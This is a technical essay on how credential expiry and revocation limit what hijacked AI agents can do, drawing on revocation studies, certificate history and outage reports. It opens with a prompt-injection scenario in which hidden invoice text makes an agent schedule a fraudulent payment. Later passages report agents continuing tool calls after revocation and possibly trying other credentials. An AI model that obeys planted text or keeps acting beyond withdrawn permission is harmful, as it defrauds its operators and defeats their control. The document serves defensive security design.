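Suppose the invoice agent could also schedule payments, and hidden text in an invoice makes it schedule one at 9:55 for the bank's 18:00 batch. The agent's token expires at 10:00, but the payment still goes out at 18:00 because the payment system checked the token when it accepted the job and does not check it again. Revoking the token at 9:56 would not stop the payment either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that stopping a request an agent has already submitted requires coordination with the service carrying it out.

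A payment scheduled for 18:00 should run only if its approval still stands then. Cancelling every waiting job when its token expires would be a poor solution, because it would also stop payments scheduled by honest agents.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to withdraw one approval, called a root, together with everything that depends on it. The goal is "root-scoped quiescence", meaning that the root can no longer cause any new effect. Work that other approvals support can continue.

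The usual steps for shutting down an agent do not always stop work it has already started. For example, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. A controller then requests cancellation of the task, gets a positive reply, revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's process has ended. Another program can still pick up the queued message and complete the reservation. MCP and A2A both let a program request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the underlying work has stopped.

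Zhu and Wang's method works as follows:

1. A central ledger records that the approval has ended. From then on, no issuer may create new credentials under it.
2. Each service that can act on the approval sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any action depending on the old approval at the moment the action would take effect. The fence applies even to jobs the service accepted earlier.
3. Each service accounts for everything that could still carry the old approval, such as credentials, queued messages, timers and reservations. It ends each item, records that it took effect before the fence, or moves it to another approval that is still valid.
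4. The services compare the messages they have sent each other. Otherwise, a message in transit could escape notice because the sender's queue and the receiver's queue both look empty.
5. The system declares the approval finished only if all the records agree. If something is still active, the answer is "not quiescent", and if a service cannot supply the evidence, the answer is "indeterminate". Waiting a long time never counts as success.

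In the payment example, if the finance manager withdrew approval at noon, the payment system's fence would reject the payment at 18:00. But if the purchasing department had separately approved the same payment, the system could move it to that approval and let it go ahead.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the central comparison, a program had already scheduled an action. In two cases, the controller only requested cancellation, and the action took effect even though the program had acknowledged the request. In one case, the ledger ended the approval but the service had no fence, and the action again took effect. In two cases with both the ledger entry and the fence, the service rejected the action. The fence also worked after a restart and against a second process that had loaded the approval before it ended.

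All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. They also wrote a separate checking program, which confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the software follows its design. It doesn't show how often late actions occur in practice, because the services were simulated on one machine and the actions were harmless records. Zhu and Wang tested neither token revocation nor expiry on its own, so the argument that these are insufficient is based on reasoning, not measurement.

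The method also needs support from every service involved. If the payment system offers no way to set up a fence or list its waiting jobs, the result remains "indeterminate", and the company has to contact whoever runs the system.

### When a service never learns of the revocation

A revocation can also fail before it reaches the program that enforces it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied systems in which agents reach their tools through gateways, programs that allow or refuse each call. A gateway keeps a local copy of an agent's permission, so it must be notified when the permission ends.

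Liu and colleagues distinguish six stages of revocation. The issuer records the revocation (C0), places a notice in a queue (C1) and gets confirmation of delivery (C2). A receiver stores the notice (C3), and every gateway starts refusing calls and confirms it has done so (C4). Separate observation then shows that no forbidden action took effect during a set period (C5). They count a revocation as complete only if the evidence includes C4 and C5, because the evidence up to C3 can look the same whether everything worked or some gateways never received the notice.

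The researchers' main experiment used 16 machines on AWS, including eight gateways and two receivers. Each receiver passed notices to four gateways. The researchers used a firewall rule to stop one receiver from reaching its gateways and left everything else running. They then revoked an agent's permission and replayed 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry.

The blocked receiver reported success and stored the notice, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls sent to them, and every call took effect. The other four gateways rejected all of theirs. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, no more calls got through.

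The failure rate was 112 in 225, or 49.8%, because the researchers cut off half of the gateways. The experiment shows what happens when a notice gets stuck at this point, but does not measure how often notices get stuck.

In another experiment, an agent using GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, chose its own actions on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call. They ran each task twice with the revocation reaching the gateway and twice with it stuck at the receiver.

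| Did the gateway learn of the revocation? | Runs with later calls | Later calls | Calls allowed | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 of 20 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 18 of 20 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateway refused them, usually stopping after one or two. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one weak model that completed only four of the experiment's 60 tasks. A more persistent agent may try other credentials it can reach when refused access.

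A five-minute credential lifetime would help with the failure that Liu and colleagues studied, since a gateway that had missed a revocation would still start refusing calls within five minutes. It would not stop the payment scheduled for 18:00, because the payment system has already checked the token and will not check it again.

### New accounts

A short-lived credential can create access that lasts much longer. While the Drift attackers were in Salesloft's GitHub account, they added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. A guest user logs in with its own credential, so ending the access used to add the guest does not remove the guest.

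An agent whose token lets it create accounts or keys could keep its access after the token expires. Five minutes is enough time to generate an API key that never expires. Shortening the token's lifetime therefore gives almost no protection, and the company should instead remove the permission. The invoice agent, for example, doesn't need to create accounts. If an agent does need the permission, the company should list every account and key it created during an incident and remove them one by one.

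### Copied data and retained information

Expiry limits how much an intruder can copy, but not how long the copy is useful. The attackers who took Cloudflare's support records in just over three minutes could search them for as long as they liked. Larsen and colleagues believe the campaign's main purpose was to find credentials for other systems. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

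Cloudflare searched the records stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens, which customers could have pasted into support requests. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August and found no sign that anyone had misused them. If the tokens had lasted only a day, they would have expired by 18 August, five days before Cloudflare heard of the breach. Short lifetimes can therefore protect credentials in data that an intruder has already copied, but not the rest of that data. A supplier's bank details, for example, may be useful to a fraudster for years.

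An agent can also keep information it has read. If the invoice agent reads those bank details at 9:55, they may remain in its working text, notes or logs after its database token expires. If it still has a valid email token at 11:00, it can send them to an outsider. To prevent this, the company has to end all of the agent's access, not only its database access. The company may also have to clear the agent's stored memory, because another agent that reads the same notes could pass the details on.

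### Actions that nobody can undo

Some harm is complete before the credential expires. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, and a company may never recover a payment that a fraudster has withdrawn. Zhu and Wang accept this limit in their method, which records actions that took effect before the fence but does not reverse them.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible, as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion does. The company likewise has eight hours to find and cancel the payment scheduled for 18:00. For emails and instant payments, the company has to decide before the agent starts whether to permit them and whether a person should approve each one.

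## Is revocation faster than waiting for expiry?

Suppose the company discovers at 13:00 that an outsider has hijacked the invoice agent, and refuses to renew its token. The agent's current token, issued at 12:20, still works until 13:20. The company can also revoke that token. If revocation takes four seconds, access ends almost 20 minutes early. If it takes 23 minutes, the token expires first.

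Parakhin warns that analyses which treat revocation as instant underestimate the damage, because they leave out the time the order spends on its way.

### The expected wait

Assume that the credential's remaining life is equally likely to be anything between 0 and its full lifetime T, and that the revocation latency R is shorter than T. The chance that the credential expires before the revocation takes effect is R/T, and in those cases the wait is R/2 on average. In all other cases the wait is R. Together,

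expected wait = (R/T)(R/2) + (1 − R/T)R = R − R²/(2T)

If R is at least as long as T, the credential always expires first and the expected wait is T/2. The longest possible wait is the smaller of R and T.

The term R²/(2T) is the average time that expiry saves when the company also revokes the credential. It is small when revocation is fast. If R is a tenth of T, for example, expiry shortens the average wait by only 5%. Revocation alone is faster on average than expiry alone when R is less than half of T.

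### How long do deleted keys keep working?

Issuers seldom publish R, but outsiders can measure it. Leon (2026) did so for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, the researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes.

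The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes. Access also faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another.

The delay occurs because a deletion reaches Google's servers at different times. An attacker whose request fails can keep trying until a request reaches a server that still accepts the key. In five further trials with machines in three regions, about half of the requests from the eastern United States and western Europe succeeded over the whole period, compared with 22% from Southeast Asia. AWS's identity system also spreads changes gradually, and AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* tells customers to verify that a change has taken effect everywhere before they depend on it.

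Ten trials give only a rough idea of the slowest case. Leon adds that an attacker could send requests much faster than the researchers did and might find a server that accepts the key for even longer.

Other credentials stopped working much sooner. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models worked for about a minute after deletion, and Google service account keys for about five seconds. Leon cites an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that AWS access keys worked for about four seconds after deletion, which was long enough to use a deleted key to create new credentials.

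Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix", saying the delay was a known property of its system. On 22 May 2026, it reopened the report as a P0 bug, its highest priority. The measurements predate the reopening and may no longer describe Google's service.

At the time of the tests, Google's website told customers that a deleted key could no longer make requests, and offered no way to check this. Leon advises customers to allow 30 minutes for a deletion and to watch for unexpected use of the key until then. The delay also affects companies that create a key for each job and delete it afterwards. A key meant to give an agent ten minutes of access could work for more than half an hour. A token with a built-in expiry time avoids this problem.

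### Five minutes or one hour?

API keys normally have no expiry time, so in Aikido's trials only deleting them could end access. The table shows the expected wait if tokens with different lifetimes had similar revocation latencies.

| Lifetime | R = 4 seconds | R = 1 minute | R = 16 minutes | No revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 seconds | 54 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 4 seconds | 1 minute | 13.9 minutes | 30 minutes |
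| 24 hours | 4 seconds | 1 minute | 15.9 minutes | 12 hours |
| 90 days | 4 seconds | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 45 days |

If revocation takes 16 minutes to take effect, revoking a five-minute token achieves nothing, because the token expires first. Revoking a one-hour token is worthwhile, since it cuts the expected wait until the token stops working from 30 minutes to 13.9. With the latencies from Aikido's fastest and slowest trials, that wait would be 7.5 and 18.6 minutes respectively.

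With a latency of four seconds, revocation is faster on average than waiting for expiry for any lifetime above eight seconds, which covers almost every practical credential. A company that could rely on this speed would gain very little after detection by shortening its token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes. The last column shows what it would gain if revocation failed.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of expiry when an agent renews early. The invoice agent's current token always has at least 10 minutes left, so with a latency of 16 minutes, the expected wait is 15.6 minutes rather than the 13.9 the formula gives.

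### Rivest's case against revocation lists

Websites have faced the choice between revocation and expiry since the 1990s. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to check who controls each site, issues the certificate. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this only helps if the browser learns of the revocation.

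A certificate authority can tell browsers which certificates it has revoked by publishing a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of revoked certificates that have not yet expired. It might publish a new list every week. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest objected that this lets the authority decide how old the evidence may be. The party that accepts a certificate should set that limit because it bears the risk of a mistake. For example, a badge reader on the door of a sensitive room may need proof no more than a day old that someone still works for the company, which a weekly list cannot provide.

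Rivest proposed that the verifier ask the certificate's holder for a newer certificate. Someone who lost their job yesterday could still show a month-old certificate, but could not get a new one today. The verifier would not have to check for revocation, because the holder would have to supply a recent certificate.

The accounting database could apply this idea to the invoice agent by checking when each token was issued. It could accept tokens up to an hour old for reading invoices, but require one less than five minutes old for the most dangerous actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details. The agent would have to renew its token before making such a change, which would give the issuer a chance to refuse.

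A new certificate does not show that the holder's private key is still safe. Rivest therefore proposed a separate service that would issue a "certificate of health" stating that nobody had reported the key as stolen. Like any revocation system, this service could not help with a theft that nobody had noticed.

Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, agree that the accepting party usually bears most of the risk, although an insurer may take it over. But demanding newer evidence requires more communication, they point out, so each verifier has to weigh the risk against the extra communication. They also defend revocation lists for cases where a few verifiers check many certificates, such as a company's internal web server that checks its employees. An accounting database used by twenty agents is much more like that server than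 like a browser visiting thousands of unrelated websites.

### Why browsers stopped relying on status checks

The main alternative to a revocation list was a live check through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the certificate authority about one certificate at a time. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) described how far this fell short of instant revocation.

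Browsers typically stored the answer about a certificate's status for several days to avoid asking again. If a browser received a good answer on Monday and the authority revoked the certificate on Tuesday, the browser might still accept the certificate until later in the week. Some authorities' servers also seemed to give outdated answers. After attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, its status server continued to report certificates as good.

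The checks also failed open, so a browser accepted the certificate if it received no answer. Browser makers allowed this because a check could fail without an attack. Airport Wi-Fi, for example, may block everything except its login page until the traveller has paid, so the browser can't check that page's certificate. But an attacker who uses a stolen key to impersonate a bank usually controls the victim's connection and could block the check, so the browser would accept the revoked certificate.

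Making browsers refuse a certificate whenever the check failed would have solved this problem but created others. Travellers could not have reached some Wi-Fi login pages, and a failure at one authority's status server would have cut off every website that used its certificates.

Topalovic and colleagues proposed certificates that last four days, the average time browsers stored a certificate's revocation status. A website would fetch a new certificate every day. To revoke access, the authority would stop issuing new ones, and browsers would reject the last certificate once it expired. Browsers already checked expiry dates, so users would need no new software.

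If an attacker blocks every status check, a stolen key could remain useful for up to a year with a one-year certificate, but only up to four days with a four-day certificate. The protection isn't perfect, because users can sometimes click through an expiry warning. A computer whose clock is wrong by a week may also reject good certificates.

Topalovic and colleagues wanted to keep some revocation alongside expiry. Google was starting to send Chrome a list of revoked certificates along with software updates. The list could stop a fraudulent certificate in less than a day, but it left out many routine revocations to save space, and it did not reach other browsers. Expiry covered both gaps. The list could deal with a certificate authority that attackers had taken over completely, which short lifetimes could not.

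### Seven days without revocation information

The rules for public websites now partly reflect this argument. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which certificate authorities and browser makers maintain together, introduced a category of short-lived certificates in March 2024. Their maximum lifetime was ten days at first and has been seven since 15 March 2026. These certificates carry no revocation information (Ristić, 2026, *Bulletproof TLS Guide*), so their use normally ends when they expire.

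Authorities may also issue longer-lived certificates, but the maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A rule change that took effect in 2024 made OCSP optional and required authorities to publish revocation lists.

Ristić writes that revocation on the public web has never worked properly and is being abandoned. That is a little too strong, given the requirement to publish revocation lists, but the web is clearly moving away from revocation. After more than 25 years of trying to make it reliable, the web's rule-makers decided that some certificates are safe enough without it.

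This history is good evidence that revocation can fail in practice even when everyone supports it in principle. It is weaker evidence about an AI agent inside one company, because the company can choose how its own database checks tokens, while a certificate authority has no control over the billions of browsers that check its certificates. The history is more relevant when an agent uses many outside services.

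A seven-day lifetime, which counts as short on the web, is also far too long for most agents. An agent making two requests a second could make about 1.2 million in that time.

### What a live check costs

Checking every request with the issuer makes revocation almost immediate but slows each request. Topalovic and colleagues cite measurements in which 91.7% of OCSP lookups took more than 100 milliseconds. At two queries a second, the invoice agent sends 7,200 queries an hour, so a check of 100 milliseconds before each one would add 12 minutes to an hour's work. A check within the company's own network could be much faster.

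In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider this delay acceptable in most cases, because in return a user can revoke an agent's access at short notice. But their design lets agents pass authority to other agents, and a service may have to check every step in that chain. With three steps at 100 milliseconds each, the delay in the invoice example would grow to 36 minutes. As an alternative, they suggest five-minute tokens, which would need contact with the issuer only once every few minutes.

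Live checks also make every verifier depend on the issuer. If the issuer is unreachable for ten minutes, the database must either refuse every agent or risk accepting one whose access the company has revoked. The checks also reveal to the issuer which services each agent uses and when. That was a privacy problem for people browsing the web, though a company may welcome this record of its own agents.

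A verifier can reduce the number of checks by fetching the revocation status at regular intervals and storing it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested this with a broker, a program that checks an agent's authority before carrying out its requests. The broker fetched the status every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting requests. The average is close to half the interval, as expected if revocations come at random times.

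The broker also treated its stored status as invalid after five seconds. When the researchers cut its connection to the revocation service, it rejected requests once that time had passed in all 1,000 test cases. This makes revocation much more dependable, but it still relies on an expiry time, in this case for the status information. An outage of more than a few seconds also stops honest agents.

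### What a pushed signal costs

An issuer can instead notify verifiers of changes, as Microsoft does with CAE. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for services to exchange security events, such as the end of a login session. A receiver can have the events sent to it or collect them at intervals. Sending events only when something changes avoids the delay that a live check adds to every request.

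To revoke a credential, the issuer must know which verifiers need the notice, and each verifier must receive it, confirm that it is genuine and apply it. Li and Feigenbaum identified a deeper weakness. Notices are sent only when a credential is revoked, so a verifier that receives none cannot tell whether the credential is still valid or the notice was lost. A revocation list sent on a schedule is safer in this respect because a verifier can see when its latest copy is too old.

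In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, four gateways still accepted a revoked agent after a receiver had stored the revocation notice. The researchers also audited eight deliberately difficult cases. A company that relied on the receiver's confirmation would have wrongly concluded that revocation had worked in seven of them, and one that waited for the gateways' own confirmations would have been wrong in five. Only also checking for forbidden actions afterwards avoided these errors. Because the cases were deliberately difficult, the numbers do not show how often revocation fails in normal use.

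They also note that no protocol can make a gateway learn of a revocation while it remains unreachable.

The expected wait can include the chance of failure. If a revocation reaches the verifier with probability p, and R is less than T, then

expected wait = p(R − R²/(2T)) + (1 − p)T/2

Microsoft's 28-hour tokens end access sooner on average than ordinary 75-minute tokens that the company cannot revoke, but only if more than 97% of revocation notices succeed. This assumes that every successful notice takes 15 minutes, the longest delay Microsoft allows for. If all notices arrive, the expected wait is 14.9 minutes for the 28-hour token, compared with 37.5 minutes for the 75-minute token. But each time a notice fails, the 28-hour token stays valid for another 14 hours on average.

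A company can avoid this trade-off by sending notices for short-lived tokens too. With the same 15-minute delay, the expected wait for the 75-minute token would be 13.5 minutes if the notice arrived and 37.5 minutes if it did not.

### When nobody orders revocation

Revocation often fails because nobody orders it. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public GitHub repositories. Of the credentials found, 543,699 still worked when tested in July 2026. Half of these had been public for at least 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

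The search counted only credentials that still worked, so it doesn't show what share of leaked credentials their owners revoke promptly. Some of those it counted may be harmless, since developers intentionally publish certain Google Maps keys in web pages. But the ages are probably too low, because the researchers dated each leak from the last change to the file, which may have come long after someone added the credential.

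Even when a leak was detected, the credential was not always revoked. GitHub forwards many of the leaked credentials it finds to their issuers, but does not require the issuers to revoke them. An issuer may hesitate because revoking a key could break a customer's service. Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reports a similar problem at AWS, where the 768 keys still gave full control of an account.

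*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes making revocation much easier to trigger, through an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". That would be a large improvement, but it would not help when only a thief has found the key, or when the system that should order the revocation has failed. Zhu and Wang note that short-lived credentials still limit an agent's access after such a failure.

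Expiry is therefore a fallback for when revocation is slow, blocked or never ordered. When a company detects misuse, it should still immediately revoke the credential and refuse to renew it. But it should choose the credential's lifetime assuming that revocation may fail, because the credential could then keep working until it expires.

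## How short should a credential lifetime be?

A shorter lifetime limits the damage if revocation fails, but it also means more renewals and less time to fix the problem when a renewal fails. The shortest lifetime the software allows may therefore not be the best choice.

### Renewal load and outage tolerance

Suppose that N agents each renew their credentials halfway through a lifetime of T seconds, as SPIRE does with certificates. Each agent renews every T/2 seconds, so the issuer handles

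renewals per second = 2N/T

Every agent's credential has at least T/2 left at any moment, so an issuer outage shorter than T/2 interrupts no agents. In a longer outage, the agents that renewed earliest lose access first, and after time T all have lost it. The table shows both effects for 100,000 agents.

| Lifetime | Renewals a second | Outage that every agent survives | Agents cut off after 10 minutes |
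|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.3 | 12 hours | None |
| 1 hour | 56 | 30 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes | 222 | 7.5 minutes | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 667 | 2.5 minutes | All |
| 1 minute | 3,333 | 30 seconds | All |

The renewal load looks manageable for large companies. LinkedIn runs five SPIRE servers per cluster, for clusters of up to 50,000 machines. With one program per machine and SPIRE's default one-hour certificates, such a cluster would need 28 renewals a second, or about six per server. Five-minute certificates would raise the rate to 67 a second per server, still far below the thousands of signatures a second that a modern server can produce. The checks before each signature may add much more load than the signing itself, especially if the issuer examines the agent's recent behaviour for signs of hijacking.

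### Six hours without new tokens

The loss of outage tolerance is more serious. On 3 February 2026, Microsoft's service for issuing managed identity tokens failed for customers in two US regions over almost six hours. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) traces the failure to a mistake the evening before, when an automatic policy cut off access to storage that new virtual machines need. When engineers restored access, all the waiting jobs resumed at once, and at 00:08 UTC their requests overloaded the token service in the East US region.

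Programs that failed to get a token retried automatically, which added to the load. Microsoft's systems then redirected the retries to the West US region and overloaded the service there too. Engineers added capacity twice, but the retries used it up. The service recovered only after engineers removed all traffic and let it back in gradually, finishing at 06:05.

If an agent renews a one-hour credential at half-life, it has at most an hour left when an outage begins. An agent that could not renew at all during those six hours would therefore have lost access by 01:08. To be sure of lasting until 06:05, it would have needed a lifetime of about 12 hours.

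Short lifetimes did not cause this outage, but they can make a similar surge worse. If 100,000 agents have five-minute tokens, all of them need new tokens after a ten-minute outage. If each tries once a second, the issuer receives 100,000 requests a second, 150 times the normal load. With one-hour tokens, only a third of the agents would be due for renewal, and they could wait because their current tokens would still work.

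Agents can reduce the surge by waiting longer after each failed attempt. According to SPIFFE, SPIRE's local helper by default multiplies the wait by 1.5 each time, up to four minutes, and varies it slightly at random. This protects the server, but an agent whose certificate has already expired may wait up to four minutes after the server comes back. Operators can set a lower maximum.

A much smaller fault can have similar effects. In December 2025, the identity company SecureAuth had a brief loss of contact between its servers running Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets. According to SecureAuth's *Cloud Services Issue* (2025), programs that depended on Vault began restarting repeatedly, automatic scaling multiplied the restarts, and the resulting connections overloaded a database. The disruption lasted about 90 minutes.

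### Making the issuer less critical

An issuer can be offline for a day with little effect if its credentials last a year, but if they last minutes it has to be reachable all the time, which also makes it easier to attack. Short lifetimes give no protection against an attacker who controls the issuer, because the attacker can create a new credential whenever the old one expires. Vega warns that someone who breaks into a SPIRE server's database could register their own programs or add their own keys to the ones that verifiers trust. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could flood the server with certificate requests.

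Running several servers helps with outages, but in the arrangement Vega describes, they share a database that can still fail or that an attacker can take over. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes a setup with two servers that share nothing. Software on each machine stays connected to both and uses whichever one answers, and verifiers accept credentials from either. If one server fails, agents can keep renewing their credentials through the other, however short the lifetimes are. But the company has to register every machine with both servers, and an attacker who breaks into either one can create credentials that work everywhere.

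Client software can also keep using an old credential when it cannot get a new one. smithy-rs' *RFC*, a design proposal for Amazon's toolkit for the Rust programming language, allows this for reliability, even though the credential may have expired. The client cannot change the expiry time that the verifier checks, so this helps only if the credential is still valid or the verifier makes an exception. But if a verifier accepted expired credentials whenever the issuer was down, a thief could keep a stolen copy working by attacking the issuer.

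### Failed renewals and wrong clocks

A single failed renewal can also interrupt an agent while the issuer is working normally. The invoice job lasts four hours and 50 minutes. If the agent renews its credential halfway through each lifetime, the job needs nine renewals with a one-hour lifetime and about 115 with a five-minute lifetime. If one renewal in 10,000 fails permanently, the chance of an interruption rises from 0.09% to 1.1%. The real increase may be larger, because a shorter lifetime leaves less time to retry.

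GitGuardian notes that a failed renewal can leave work half finished and hard to restart safely. For example, an agent might send a payment and lose access before recording it in the ledger. If it restarts from the ledger, it may pay the supplier twice. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank reject the duplicate. The agent's software can also check how much time its credential has left before starting two changes that must both be completed.

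Clock errors matter more as lifetimes get shorter. A database whose clock is five minutes fast rejects a five-minute token as soon as the issuer creates it, but accepts a one-hour token for 55 minutes. A clock that is five minutes slow doubles the usable life of a five-minute token. The cause of a rejection can be hard to find because, as SPIFFE warns, the error messages do not mention the clock. A company can largely prevent these problems by synchronising and monitoring its servers' clocks.

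Long-lived credentials cause interruptions too. On 8 February 2026, some users of government smart cards could not sign in to Login.gov, the US government's login service, for an hour and 21 minutes. The official explanation, reproduced in Pingoru's *Login.gov incident* (2026), was that certificates on the service's machines had expired. A yearly renewal is easy to forget, whereas a renewal every half hour has to be automated from the start. Outages like this one are therefore better evidence for automation than for long lifetimes.

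Unreliable renewal can also undo the security benefit of short lifetimes. GitGuardian reports that some teams keep a longer-lived credential in reserve because their renewal process is fragile. Suppose a company cuts its token lifetime from an hour to five minutes, reducing the average time left on a stolen token from 30 minutes to 2.5. If the change leads developers to replace one token in 1,000 with a 90-day key, and thieves are equally likely to steal any credential, the average rises to 67 minutes, which is worse than the 30 minutes the company started with.

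### What shorter web certificates cost

Public websites are making a similar change more slowly. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) presented the plan to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Once a certificate authority has confirmed that an applicant controls a website's name, it will be able to reuse that check for only ten days, also down from 398.

In 2020, certificate authorities refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily, and Apple imposed the 398-day limit on them. *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that they put up little resistance to the 47-day limit. This suggests that issuers can handle the extra load, but it is weaker evidence that websites can, and they suffer most when a renewal fails.

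Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, also offers certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. Before introducing them, it had to consider issuing 20 times as many certificates, according to a statement in Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let’s Encrypt* (2024). That estimate is reasonable if every site switches. Certbot, a popular renewal program, renews a 90-day certificate when a third of its life is left and a six-day one when half is left, as Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports. A site that switches therefore renews every 80 hours instead of every 60 days, or 18 times as often.

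In *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, Ristić (2026) is less concerned about the load than about the smaller margin for error. A program that tries once a day has about 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate before it expires, but only about three to renew a six-day one. Ristić concludes that a company using six-day certificates needs people working at weekends, though not on call.

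Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six-day certificates the default. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that some customers have not fully automated renewal or are not comfortable with such a short lifetime. Let's Encrypt will instead cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years. According to Ristić's *Bulletproof TLS Guide*, too few companies have adopted very short lifetimes to tell whether they cause more outages.

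Issuers sometimes have to stop issuing certificates on purpose. On 17 February 2026, Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, reported an incident that would force it to halt issuance. In May, Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates because some certificates linking its new signing keys to its older ones lacked a required field, according to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). A website that renews a six-day certificate halfway through its lifetime has at least 80 hours to wait out such a halt or switch to another authority.

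If an agent tries to renew a five-minute token halfway through its lifetime and the renewal fails, it may have only two and a half minutes before the token expires, which is too short for a person to fix anything. Automatic renewal can work at a very large scale, as it does on the web, but that doesn't show that lifetimes of minutes are safe. Systems such as SPIRE, whose tokens last five minutes by default, provide better evidence for lifetimes that short.

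### A simple model of the best lifetime

A company can weigh the cost of renewals against the harm from stolen copies. The following model is an illustration, not an industry standard. It uses three numbers:

- c is the average cost of a renewal, including the occasional failure.
- λ (lambda) is the number of times thieves copy an agent's credential per hour of operation.
- h is the harm that a thief does per hour of access.

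If the agent renews once per lifetime, renewals cost c/T an hour. A thief has T/2 hours on average, so thefts cost λhT/2 an hour. Together,

cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

As T increases, renewals cost less and thefts cost more. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, which gives the best lifetime:

T* = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose thieves copy the credential once in 10,000 hours, or about once every 14 months of continuous work, and do $10,000 of harm an hour. The computing cost of a renewal is tiny, so c, the cost of each renewal, depends mainly on failures. If one renewal in 1,000 fails and each failure costs $50, c is $0.05 and the best lifetime is 19 minutes. More reliable renewal makes a shorter lifetime worthwhile. If only one renewal in 50,000 fails, c is $0.001 and the best lifetime is 2.7 minutes.

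The exact lifetime matters little near the optimum, since one twice or half as long as T* raises the total cost by only 25%. Renewing each credential halfway through its lifetime doubles the number of renewals and lets a thief who copies the current credential use it for 3T/4 on average, but these changes make T* only 15% longer.

The assumption that harm grows steadily with time is less reliable. If a thief does most of the harm in the first minute, a 19-minute lifetime prevents very little of it.

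The model also covers only thieves who cannot renew, so a company that includes hijacked agents in λ will choose too short a lifetime.

Few companies can estimate the theft rate λ well, yet the best lifetime depends on it. With c at $0.05 and h at $10,000, the best lifetime is 1.9 minutes if thefts happen once in 100 hours and 3.2 hours if they happen once in a million hours. The model also treats c as fixed, although a shorter lifetime leaves less time to retry and may cause more failures. For a company whose issuer is often unavailable, T* is probably too short.

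### Choosing lifetimes for three agents

For the most powerful credentials, GitGuardian recommends the shortest lifetimes that a system can reliably support. It suggests 5 to 15 minutes for agents that work with a user, 15 to 60 minutes for routine background jobs, and one to six hours for some stages of longer jobs. GitGuardian sells credential security, and it bases these ranges on general best practice, not measurements. They are sensible starting points, but a long job doesn't by itself justify a long lifetime, because the agent can renew its credential. A longer lifetime makes sense if an interruption would cause serious problems.

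The table applies the model to three agents, assuming one theft in 10,000 hours for each. The other figures are also illustrative.

| Agent | Harm per hour (h) | Cost per renewal (c) | Model's best lifetime | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads stock levels | $10 | $0.05 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Pays invoices | $10,000 | $0.05 | 19 minutes | 15 minutes, with a separate credential for each payment |
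| Runs overnight and cannot resume | $1,000 | $0.40 | 2.8 hours | 3 hours |
| Runs overnight and can resume | $1,000 | $0.01 | 27 minutes | 30 minutes |

The stock agent can only read data, and a thief gains little from that data. The model gives a lifetime of ten hours, but following NIST's recommended one-hour maximum adds only about four cents an hour and still leaves 30 minutes to wait out an issuer outage. This result would not apply to an agent that reads suppliers' bank details, because copying them could do serious harm.

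One fraudulent transfer by the payment agent could do more harm than hours of reading invoices. The company can give the agent a 15-minute credential for reading invoices and preparing payments, and require it to request a separate credential for each payment. The payment credential works once, for a particular recipient and amount, and expires after two minutes. If the issuer is down, the payment waits, but a delayed payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one. A hijacked agent could still request a payment credential, so large payments and new recipients should also need a person's approval.

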